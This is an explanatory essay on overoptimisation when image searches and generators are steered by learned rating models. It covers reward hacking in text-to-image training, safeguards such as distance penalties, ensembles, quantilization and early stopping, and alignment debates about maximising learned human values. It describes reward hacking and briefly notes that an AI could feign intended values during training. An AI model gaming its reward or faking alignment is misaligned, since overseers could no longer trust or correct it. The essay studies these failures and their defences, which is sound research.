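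Three surgeons are a small and unusual sample, but Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found a similar gap among 54 other people. These participants gave AI faces an average of 4.58 out of 7 and real ones 3.55. The researchers matched each AI face to a real one for features such as age and facial structure, and cropped every picture to a grey oval without hair, so styling and colour can't explain the difference. However, the real faces came from a research database, not a modelling agency.

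Nautilus gives three possible reasons why generated faces tend to be attractive. People post flattering photographs online, and photographers prefer attractive subjects, so the people in the training pictures are better-looking than the general population. People who rated the generators' early output may have pushed the generators toward conventional beauty. And a generator tends to combine the most common features of many faces, which makes its faces more average than real ones.

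Explaining beauty by averageness is nearly the opposite of explaining it by exaggeration. If people like average faces best, a correct model of beauty gives its highest ratings to faces in the middle of the range, and a search that keeps enlarging the eyes is following an error in the model. López and Triesch (2025), in *Humans and variational autoencoders agree*, cite experiments in which averageness and femininity made faces attractive while symmetry and youth did not. People might still prefer somewhat exaggerated feminine features, so this result doesn't rule out a taste for exaggeration altogether.

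The two ideas also overlap. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* counts averaged faces as supernormal because they are more symmetrical than any natural face. Nitzan Kenig, the surgeon who led the 2026 experiment, told Nautilus that the desirable features all occur together unattainably often. A face can therefore be exceptional in its combination of features even if each measurement is ordinary.

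Not all AI faces are average, either. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), people rated faces from a diffusion model as more distinctive than real ones. The experiment was about which faces look real, so it doesn't settle what makes them attractive, but it casts doubt on averageness as an explanation for every generator. None of these faces had been evolved for a high rating. They show where a search would start, and people already like them, so exaggeration has less room to help.

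### Does human selection have a ceiling?

If people had an unlimited taste for exaggeration, a search they steered themselves should keep producing more exaggerated results. The longest experiment of this kind used music. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, in which 6,931 listeners rated short loops of sound on a five-point scale and the better-rated loops bred. Over 2,513 generations, noise turned into music with pleasing chords and rhythms. Most of the improvement came early, and evolution then slowed.

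It looks as though the loops had become as pleasant as listeners could wish, but MacCallum and colleagues reached a different conclusion by using the Price equation, a general description of evolution:

change in average appeal = cov(w, z)/w̄ + mean(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is how many offspring it has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in appeal. The covariance measures the gain from letting better loops breed more. The other term is usually a loss, because mutation and recombination spoil some of what made the parents good. If selection adds 0.3 points per generation and mutation and recombination remove 0.3, average appeal does not change, even though listeners are still choosing better loops.

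In DarwinTunes, the slowdown came mostly from less faithful inheritance. According to BEACON Center, the biologist Chris Adami pointed to clear chords and complex rhythms. These tended to occur together in appealing loops, but recombination probably kept separating them. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence of a limit to taste. Copying the best loops unchanged into each new generation, as Ponce and colleagues did with images, would have prevented some of the loss.

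In New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism*, the composer Joan Arnau Pàmies pointed out that all the loops had the same tempo and metre, and mostly the same pitch centre, so listeners could not have bred faster or wilder rhythms even if they wanted to. He also objected that "pleasing" reflected one musical tradition, and quoted musicians who love dense electronic noise. Selection by an average rating would have removed what those musicians like, much as it removes unusual pictures. DarwinTunes shows that people can steer a long search without ending in absurdity, but they might not have done so in a less restricted space.

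### Fresh ratings along the path

The test proposed earlier, in which new people compare images saved at successive stages of a search, could separate the two explanations if it also included the best ordinary pictures of the same subject. If people come to rate the saved images above those pictures and the ratings keep rising, the exaggeration is to people's taste. If the ratings fall while the model's predictions rise, the exaggeration is the model's mistake. If the ratings rise and then fall, the peak would show how much of the exaggeration people like.

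The comparison with the best ordinary pictures is essential, because a search can beat random output just by avoiding deformed images, as probably happened with Roziere and colleagues' cats. A second search from the same starting images, guided by people's actual ratings, would also help. If both searches exaggerated the same features, a fault in the model would be an unlikely cause.

A different group of people should rate each stage of an evolutionary run, because extreme images can change how people judge ordinary ones. Nautilus describes a study in which 570 mock recruiters assessed job applicants. After seeing a profile with an AI-generated face, they rated candidates with real photographs 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness and 0.15 points lower on willingness to hire. Someone who has just seen images from the end of a run might likewise find the early ones dull.

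### Reaction and endorsement

Even if new human ratings rose throughout the search, people might not want the images it found. An oystercatcher can respond so strongly to a giant egg that it sits on it while its own eggs go cold. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* notes that supernormal stimuli can draw animals into behaviour that threatens their survival. When people rate how attractive, frightening or gripping an image is, the rating measures their reaction within a few seconds. It doesn't measure whether they would endorse that reaction on reflection and choose to have more of it.

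The answers may differ because someone can honestly give an artificial face 8 out of 10 and still wish that their daughter saw fewer such faces. Kenig worries that these images set beauty standards no one can meet. He says that young people increasingly bring chatbots' suggestions to surgery consultations, though he thinks this can also help them consider reasonable changes. The evidence of harm that Nautilus cites comes mainly from earlier research on beauty filters, so the effect of fully generated faces is less certain. But if these faces do make people unhappier with their own looks, a more accurate model of attractiveness would only find more faces that have this effect.

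People sometimes still endorse a strong reaction after reflection. They choose to watch horror films, and a patient in exposure therapy may want a picture that is unpleasant to look at. Considered answers can also mislead, since people may say what sounds respectable and deny a harmless pleasure. An experimenter could record people's immediate ratings, then ask a day later which images they would want to see again or have a program make more of. Researchers testing evolved images have mostly asked people which picture they preferred or how frightened they felt. A search could pass all of those tests and still produce pictures that viewers would rather not have seen.

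## What keeps the search within what people would endorse?

Fresh human ratings can show that a search has gone wrong, but they don't prevent or repair the damage. Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested come from a related field, where developers train image generators by reinforcement learning. A rating model scores the generator's images, and training adjusts the generator's weights so that it makes high-scoring images more often. Researchers in this field usually call overoptimisation "reward hacking".

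### Reward hacking in trained generators

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several kinds of score to see how each distorted its images. Training on HPS, the family of preference models that includes HPSv3, led to oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, and the generator began to collapse after about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 training steps. Training on an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, led to plain scenes with little besides the object, as did training on ORM, an AI model trained to judge whether a picture matches its description. None of the scores prevented malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

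Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier, but the colours stayed too strong and the malformed objects remained. Adding scores together can't remove a fault that none of them penalises. Hong and colleagues checked this with 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, counting a tie as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward and only 42% for the LAION aesthetic predictor. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

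Their remedy, ArtifactReward, needed only about 200 labelled images. They asked a general AI model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and a program repeatedly reworded the question, keeping the versions that best separated clean images from faulty ones. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The clean image scored higher in 80% of the pairs, though that figure is inflated if the pairs overlapped with the images used to choose the wording.

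Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. With a larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. GPT-4o assigned these scores and may share some errors with the AI model behind ArtifactReward, so the scores are weaker evidence than new human ratings would be.

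Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame two things for reward hacking. One is that developers set the same target score for every prompt, although good pictures of some subjects can't score as high as good pictures of others. Once a picture has reached its realistic limit, only the rating model's errors can raise its score further. The other is inaccurate rating models. CLIP predicted people's choices between images 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88%. (The same group developed ICT and one of the two test collections, which may favour it.)

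For each prompt, Ba and colleagues generated 50 images and scored them with several rating models. They kept the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image matched or beat on every score. Training then pulled the generator's other images toward scores on that frontier, so the targets were ones the generator had already reached. People preferred the results to the untrained generator's images 76% of the time, and to images from six other trained versions 61% to 80% of the time. All seven percentages match whole numbers out of 93, which suggests about 93 judgements per comparison and a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. An evolutionary search could do something similar by capping fitness at the best score of ordinary images of the same subject. A predicted fear of 157 would then have given Pegler and colleagues' synthetic spiders no more fitness than the highest-scoring ordinary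 spider image.

Reward hacking can also make a generator's images more alike. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) optimised the LAION aesthetic score. They checked for overoptimisation by using ImageReward to see whether the pictures were getting worse, and measured diversity as the average perceptual difference between images.

| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward (check) | Diversity |
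|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT (training by gradients) | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV (their method) | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL (with a penalty for leaving the original generator) | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAS (search, generator unchanged) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

DAV alternates between searching for good images and training the generator on what the search finds. Its penalised version scored about a point lower on aesthetics than the unpenalised one, but did better on the other two measures. DAS, in the last row, is the most relevant here because it searches a fixed generator, as evolution does, while all the other methods in the table train the generator. It matched DRaFT's aesthetic score without losing any diversity.

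A fixed generator can't lose its ability to draw a tennis racket, and an experimenter can discard a bad run without repairing anything. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that optimising the starting noise for the aesthetic score kept about 99% of the original diversity, and that raising any one of three rating models' scores also raised the other two. But rating models can agree and still all be wrong, and *PAST* (2026) describes reward hacking in trained generators as unresolved, so a search still needs its own safeguards.

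### Staying close to ordinary images

One safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting image:

fitness = M(G(z)) − β · D(G(z), G(z₀))

Here z₀ is the starting latent vector, D measures how different the two images are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and Htin's beauty filter used a version of this penalty to keep faces recognisable.

The distance has to be measured between images because a tiny change in the starting noise can produce a very different picture. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the two runs of the generator as they turn noise into an image. They add up the squared size of the denoising network's correction at each step, and the penalty depends on the difference between the two runs' totals. This is a rough measure, since two unlike pictures could have the same total, but it worked reasonably well. On a separate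 measure of distance from ordinary images, MIRA scored 0.063 and the gradient method DNO scored 0.281. When the goal was a darker picture, DNO produced an almost black image without the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat.

In one study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in a separate study with the larger SDXL the figure was only 56%. The penalty also lowers the scores that a search can reach. When the goal was a high aesthetic score and both methods had the same running time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to the best of 50 random ones only 53% of the time. Much of MIRA's advantage over DNO therefore seems to come from avoiding damage to the images. MIRA uses gradients, but an evolutionary algorithm could subtract the same penalty, because it needs only the final score.

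A penalty on distance from the original generator can also merely delay reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty slowed reward hacking during training, but that images with equal scores had much the same faults with or without it. A firm limit on distance avoids this but also excludes good images further away. Small mutations, like those that protected EvolGAN's Pokémon drawings, do not set a firm limit, because many of them can add up to a large change. Large steps are riskier. In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025), searches with wide steps sometimes ended in completely white images when the goal was brightness, and in single-coloured ones when the goal was a small file.

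Another option is to confine the search to latent vectors that the generator handles well, such as those on the Gaussian shell. Jajal and colleagues point out that mutation can stay there by shuffling the numbers in a vector instead of changing them. This prevents broken images, but the search can still find intact images that the rating model overrates, such as a blank picture, which can come from ordinary noise.

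The search should therefore also stay near images that people have rated. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) argues for combining this limit with caution about the predicted ratings, because that caution alone doesn't ensure a valid image. Together the two limits may leave little room for anything new, as in Valevicius and colleagues' animal-only space.

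### Penalising disagreement

A single rating model gives no warning when it is guessing. Several models trained on different samples of the ratings tend to agree on familiar images and to disagree on strange ones, so a search can subtract a penalty for their disagreement:

fitness = average prediction − λ · variance of the predictions

Suppose three models give picture A scores of 7, 7 and 8, and picture B scores of 10, 10 and 4. B has the higher average, 8 against 7.33, but also a much higher variance, 8 against 0.22. If fitness is the average minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, A gets 7.22 and B gets 4, so the search keeps A. A simpler rule is to use the lowest score as the fitness, which is 7 for A and 4 for B. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) uses a harsher rule that gives a candidate no reward once the models' disagreement passes a threshold.

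Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested rating models on 27,500 generated images. Three people had judged whether each image matched its description. PickScore gave a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one 76% of the time. This rose to 78% when Kim and colleagues also compared the score with those for similar but wrong descriptions, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". It rose to 82% when they added a second model, ImageReward, and a rule for combining the two. Because they added both at once, we can't tell how much the rule contributed. In human evaluation, a generator trained on the combined scores had twice as many wins for matching the description as one trained on the ordinary scores.

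In experiments with text, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that optimising the average of several reward models still led to overoptimisation, but adding a penalty for disagreement among them prevented it. However, such a penalty can also steer the search away from unfamiliar images that people would have liked.

Errors shared by all the models are a more serious weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes several cases in which ensembles of reward models for text did not prevent reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the combined score from several evaluators kept rising while a language model's accuracy on maths problems fell. Rating models built on the same pretrained network can make the same errors, and training them on different samples of ratings won't reveal this.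 Building them on different networks should help, but Hong and colleagues' results show that quite different models can still miss the same malformed objects.

The model used to test these methods can also share errors with the rating model that guided the search. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling* used cautious rating models trained on the AVA contest photographs and judged the results mainly with the LAION aesthetic predictor. The results were better than with an ordinary rating model, but the LAION predictor was also trained largely on AVA.

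*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that using several models takes more memory and computing time than using one. In an evolutionary search with a diffusion model, though, generating each image usually takes far more computation than scoring it.

### Rating evolved images and retraining

People can correct shared errors by rating some of the evolved images. The rated images then become new training data. In the invented fang example, a few ratings of very large fangs would expose the model's error.

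ArtifactReward is the nearest practical example, since about 200 labelled images were enough for it to detect a fault that existing models mostly missed. However, it detects only one broad kind of fault and does not measure how frightening or beautiful an image is. A retrained model may also learn to reject images it should accept, as Nguyen and colleagues' classifier did when it began to reject recognisable Picbreeder pictures. The new training data should therefore include evolved images that people liked as well as the failures.

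Some faults are simple enough to check for without retraining the rating model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a separate score that penalises garbled text nobody asked for. For faults that are hard to recognise in a single picture, it compares the new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. Such checks take little work to add once someone has noticed the fault, but the search may then produce a different one. People therefore have to keep looking at new images, and those who supply training data can't also serve as the independent test.

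### Keeping a varied set

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to fill its population with relatives of one high-scoring image. Quality-diversity algorithms keep a varied set of high-scoring images. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The experimenter chooses a few features and makes a cell for each combination of their values, for instance ten levels of brightness by ten kinds of animal. Each of the 100 cells keeps its own highest-scoring image, so a dark image of a spider can't replace a bright image of a snake, even if it scores higher.

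In the same year, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune proposed Innovation Engines, which use a trained network to define the cells. Their version had a cell for each of 1,000 object classes, and each cell kept the image that the network assigned to its class with the most confidence. The images varied widely, and an image evolved for one class sometimes became the ancestor of the best image in another.

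Variety doesn't make the scores correct. The same group had used MAP-Elites to produce many of its fooling images, so a grid can fill up with different mistakes. The grid still helps as a safeguard because it makes mistakes easier to find. If people disagree with the model mainly about the dark cells, the model probably overrates darkness. A search that returned only its top image might never reveal that pattern. The main drawback is a slower search, because 10,000 candidates spread evenly over 100 cells leave only 100 for each.

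### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during a search, the easiest remedy is to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this pattern as common when a program picks the best of more and more candidates. But M(G(z)) may still be rising at the peak, so the decision to stop has to be based on something else.

Damage becomes visible too late to be a good signal. Lee and colleagues used the last versions of DDPO and DRaFT saved before obvious overoptimisation, but the models' ImageReward scores had already fallen from 0.90 to 0.27 and 0.19 respectively. Ba and colleagues looked for earlier signs by having GPT-4o regularly compare new images with descriptions of mild damage. If it detected a problem, the program removed the rating model responsible and returned to an earlier version of the generator. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5%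 of the time, and each check cost about 1.5 cents.

Stopping the search early is an easy way to catch known kinds of collapse. It probably works less well for subtler failures, such as a spider that looks well formed but is no longer frightening. Ba and colleagues also object that stopping early leaves the cause of the failure in place. They are right, but an experimenter who only needs a good image can accept that.

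### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as an alternative to choosing the highest-scoring option. The method takes options from a trusted source, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a framework for error-tolerant agents. For images, the source could be the generator's ordinary output. With q = 0.01, a program that generated 1,000 images would choose at random among the 10 with the highest scores.

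No image can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary output. If one ordinary image in 10,000 is disastrous, the chance of choosing one is at most 1% when q is 0.01. If the model overrates disastrous images, a program that picks the image with the highest predicted rating from a large enough batch could choose one almost every time.

In the earlier example, where the model overrated one image in 1,000 by 10 points, the top image in a batch of 1,000 had an expected human judgement of about 1.37. Choosing at random from the top 10 raises this to about 2.4, because on average only one of the ten is overrated.

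*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Let k be the average harm from ordinary options that the proxy leaves out. After quantilization, the average harm left out is at most k/q. This requires that the proxy never underr ​ate an option. Otherwise, hidden benefits elsewhere could offset serious harm among the top-scoring options, making k misleadingly small. Rating models do underrate images, as the aesthetic predictor's scores for Picasso suggest, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

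In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilization served the designer's real goal better than maximising the proxy. It clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in a hopping task, when it imitated the top 1% of attempts. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

Evolution also weakens quantilization's guarantee because the effects of selection compound. Breeding from the top half of a population is mild selection in one generation, but each generation can double the share of an overrated type of image. Ignoring mutation and crossover, 20 generations could multiply that share by as much as 2²⁰, or about a million. Quantilization therefore suits random sampling from the generator much better than a long evolutionary run.

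A softer variant lets any candidate win, with a probability that rises with its score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robots choosing among 75 candidate actions. It found only a modest benefit, and no single setting worked best for both safety and success. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a related method that still needs tuning, but has one setting instead of two.

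### An illustrative protocol

The following plan for a frightening-image search combines several of these safeguards. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

1. **Initial ratings.** A generator makes 1,000 animal pictures. Three hundred people who have agreed to see frightening images each rate 100 of them from 0 to 100, which gives 30 ratings per picture. Five rating models learn from different samples of 800 pictures, and the other 200 serve as a test.
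2. **Search.** Each generation has 200 candidates. The fitness is the average of the five predictions minus their standard deviation.
3. **Check.** After every 25 generations, or 5,000 candidates, 40 new people rate 60 pictures in mixed order. Twenty are high-scoring evolved images without near-duplicates, 20 are random images from the generator, and 20 are the best-rated pictures from the first step.
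4. **Stopping rule.** The gap is the average prediction minus the panel's average rating for the evolved images, less the same difference for the random images. If the gap exceeds 10 points, the search stops and returns to the last check it passed.

Subtracting the difference for random images prevents a false alarm when a panel happens to be harder to frighten than the original raters. The results might look like this:

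| Generation | Predicted fear, evolved | Panel's rating, evolved | Prediction minus rating, random images | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58 | 55 | 1 | 2 | Continue |
| 50 | 70 | 62 | 2 | 6 | Continue |
| 75 | 84 | 60 | −1 | 25 | Stop, return to 50 |

The drop from 62 to 60 could easily be chance. If each person's average rating of the evolved images, relative to the random ones, has a standard deviation of about 15 points, the average for a panel of 40 has a standard error of 15/√40, or about 2.4 points. The gap of 25 is far too large to be chance, so we can see the problem from it before the ratings have clearly fallen.

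Suppose the panel at generation 50 rated the best ordinary pictures 54 on average. The evolved images, at 62, would then be a real improvement on choosing from the original collection. To continue past generation 50, the experimenter could have other people rate 100 images from generations 50 to 75, retrain the models, and resume from generation 50 with a new panel at each check.

The plan needs 37,200 ratings before the search stops, with 30,000 at the start and 2,400 at each of three checks. Asking 30 people to rate all 15,000 candidates would take 450,000. For a search of only 1,000 candidates, having people rate every image would take fewer ratings than using the rating model.

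### When the ratings measure the wrong thing

Even if the ratings measure the wrong thing, the gap between the model's predictions and the panel's ratings can stay at zero throughout the search. The panel answers the same question as the people who supplied the training data, so close agreement shows only that the model predicts those answers well. For instance, new voters would probably have confirmed the Nightmare Machine's ranking without revealing that it hardly reflected how anxious the faces made people.

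The other safeguards have the same limitation. Rating models trained on answers to the same misguided question will give similar ratings, and retraining adds more answers to that question. Staying close to the generator's ordinary images preserves their flaws, including a tendency to show doctors as white men. An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people, since a picture that mildly unsettles most viewers may terrify someone with a phobia.

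Before the search begins, an experimenter has to decide what the images are for and ask whether they serve that purpose. For exposure therapy, the question might be whether a patient can keep looking at the picture until the fear subsides. The most frightening picture would often be the wrong one to show. Answering this question would require following patients over several sessions, which is much slower than collecting ratings.

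## What do these images show about training AI on learned human values?

Many researchers hope to give AI systems good goals by training them on examples of what people value. The learned model of values would guide the AI as a rating model guides an image search. In 2022, image generators became a test case in a dispute about whether such a model could be good enough.

### Faces without noses

The dispute began in 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail. In his best-known example, an AI's goals include everything people care about except avoiding boredom. If it were powerful, it might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment, because nothing in its goals discourages repetition.

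Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, and the worst failure she could remember from such systems was a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and Yudkowsky's example has little bearing on those.

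Grace thinks that if AI learns her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does. She also points out that people's values differ, so having an AI with slightly wrong values in charge might be no worse than having another person in charge. She concedes that an AI could pretend to have the intended values during training, and then its real values could be almost anything.

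### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered on Twitter that a network may well have learned what a face is, but that the image it scores as most face-like would not look very human. Producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image with the highest face score.

One defender of Grace's analogy took "most face-like" to mean the most probable point in a generator's latent space, which is a vector of zeros. StyleGAN2 turns that vector into a normal face. This result may not carry over to diffusion models, which can produce poor images from starting noise that is too close to zero. A critic objected that probability is the wrong measure, because someone who wants an excellent essay needs the one that scores highest for quality, and the most probable text may be one word repeated to the end of the page.

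The participants mostly relied on predictions, but experiments described earlier come close to the test Soares had in mind. Many of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's fooling images were unrecognisable, as was one set of Pegler and colleagues' synthetic spiders, but neither search used a generator to keep its images realistic. Nguyen and Htin's beauty filter used one, and its results still looked like people.

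However, looking human is a low standard. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments, raising the scores of pictures of people often changed their apparent race. The faces still looked human, and a viewer who saw only the final picture would not have noticed that something important had changed.

### Sampling and maximising

Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces image x, and R(x) the score that a learned model gives it. Sampling means drawing x at random from p. Maximising means finding the x with the highest R(x), however improbable it is under p. A family of distributions connects the two:

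p_β(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βR(x))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly the score counts. With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling. As β grows, high-scoring images become more likely, until only the highest-scoring images the generator can produce remain.

Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image. Ordinary ones score 0, good ones score 2, and rare oddities that the rating model badly overrates score 6.

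| β | Ordinary (score 0) | Good (score 2) | Overrated (score 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 54% | 44% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Weak selection for the predicted rating helps here, because it makes good images four times as common while odd images stay rare. Doubling the selection pressure makes odd images the most common kind.

Defenders of the analogy argued that Soares had misdescribed modern image generators. A diffusion model samples from the images that fit a prompt rather than searching for the one with the highest face score, and extra computation makes it better at this without making its images more extreme. An AI could plan in the same way, by sampling from realistic plans that are likely to achieve a goal. The danger would then be a realistic plan for the wrong thing, as if someone asked for a picture of a happy person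 and got a lifelike picture of a corpse.

Under the formula, this is correct as long as β stays fixed. More computation brings the samples closer to p_β, but only a larger β moves p_β toward the extremes. Critics replied that people will want a larger β. When a classifier steers a diffusion model, the images stay realistic because the method gives up some score for typicality. The sacrifice is small for faces, which are common in the training pictures. One critic predicted that if a model were trained on every kind of picture except faces, steering it toward faces with a classifier would produce nightmarish ones or none at all. The best plans may be as unfamiliar to a planner as faces would be to that model, so the planner could find them only by giving up the protection that typicality provides.

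Asking for a sufficiently rare sample can amount to maximising. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* imagined a video game in which fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ random sequences of button presses defeats the first boss. A network trained on a million random sequences would have no wins in its training data. If a user asked it for a winning sequence, it would have to produce one from a region it had learned nothing about. Image generators do make pictures of things that never appeared together in their training data, but this does not guarantee that they can meet very rare requests.

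### Evolution lies in between

Evolutionary search over a generator moves along this scale as it runs. Suppose each image in a very large population leaves exact copies of itself in proportion to exp(sR), where s is the strength of selection. After t generations, the population follows p_β with β = st. With s = 0.1, the share of overrated images rises from one in 10,000 at the start to 72% after 20 generations (β = 2) and more than 99% after 30 (β = 3).

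Real searches use small populations, which may not contain the rare image at the start, but they also mutate and recombine images. Mutation can produce the rare image later, so the general pattern holds. A short run stays close to sampling, while a long one approaches the highest score possible for any image the generator can draw.

When a good generator keeps the images realistic, the overrated ones are mostly intact pictures, like the dark Pokémon images and the blurry paintings. The defenders therefore seem to be right about what failure looks like in this case. A critic could fairly answer that a realistic failure is harder to spot than a monstrous one.

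### How close is close enough?

Grace writes d for the distance between an AI's values and human ones, and asks whether d is small enough. The forecaster Ege Erdil, who was less worried about AI than Grace but found her argument weak, doubted that one number could describe such a difference. In a recorded debate with Erdil, Ronny Fernandez, who thought this part of her case was its strongest, proposed one. If U is what you value and V is what the AI values,

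d = U(best outcome by U) − U(best outcome by V)

d is how much you lose, by your own standards, when the AI fully achieves its objective. The invented fangs example shows how much d depends on which images the AI can reach. If the search is limited to fang sizes that people have rated, the image the model rates highest also has the highest true fear, so d is 0. If the search can go up to size 2, the model's top-rated image has a true fear of 0 when one with a fear of 5 was available, so d is 5. The model is the same in both cases, so we cannot judge whether it is close enough from its accuracy on ordinary examples.

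Erdil and Fernandez agreed that d would be large even between the two of them if either could remake the universe. Grace could accept that, because she compares a future run by a slightly misaligned AI with one run by some other person. But their point makes her comparison less comforting, since most people would object to giving any one person that much power.

### Does training remove the errors?

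If training could make a learned model accurate everywhere, maximising its score would be safe. Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) treats adversarial examples as evidence on whether training can do this. Davis agrees with Grace that learned models seldom miss one big thing, but worries about the unnatural inputs that an enormous search would find.

In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but make the model fail. He doubted that more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every small variation of an image correctly, instead of most of them, just takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

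An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues shows how a model can look perfect in tests and still have squiggles. They trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point was on. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side of it. A search could find these points even though random tests never hit them.

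Davis finds more hope in adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits this way. To fool it, an attacker then had to make changes that people would notice, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs also changed what people saw. Together, these results suggest to Davis that the squiggles can be removed, though he says he is not an expert. Madry and colleagues warn that their networks may still be vulnerable to other attacks, including ones that, like evolution, don't use gradients.

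Other researchers disagree about what causes the weakness. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues describe removing from a dataset the patterns that small changes can destroy. Networks trained on the altered dataset in the ordinary way resisted attacks on normal pictures much better, so ordinary training does not produce the weakness on every dataset. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a 2024 post by Stanislav Fort, presents a different defence, in which a network classifies several blurred and noisy versions of a picture at once. A commenter suggested that using several resolutions also helps when generating images, because the search has to create overall structure instead of a patch of texture.

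Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking such defences, is less optimistic. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he says that nobody needs to fear a picture of a cat being classified as guacamole, but that such images point to something fundamental about all machine learning models: an attacker can easily make them perform very badly.

The strongest challenge in the comments on Davis's essay came from Wei Dai, who thinks adversarial training treats symptoms rather than the underlying problem. It needs a list of permitted changes, and it usually assumes that an image close to a labelled one deserves the same label. There is no such list when the "attacker" is a powerful AI that may do anything to the world, and the assumption fails because small changes to the world can matter a great deal. One changed digit in a prescription, for example, can kill the patient.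 Developers could ask people to label the new cases instead, but this would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. This worry is more than theoretical because people may respond too strongly to supernormal stimuli.

Wei Dai also complained that networks rely too much on fine texture. Another commenter replied that this weakens with scale. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96% of the time, and a vision model with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time. That is progress toward human vision, but it was measured on a fixed set of pictures. Testing whether the model is safe to maximise would require searching for pictures on which it still disagrees with people.

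### From images to plans

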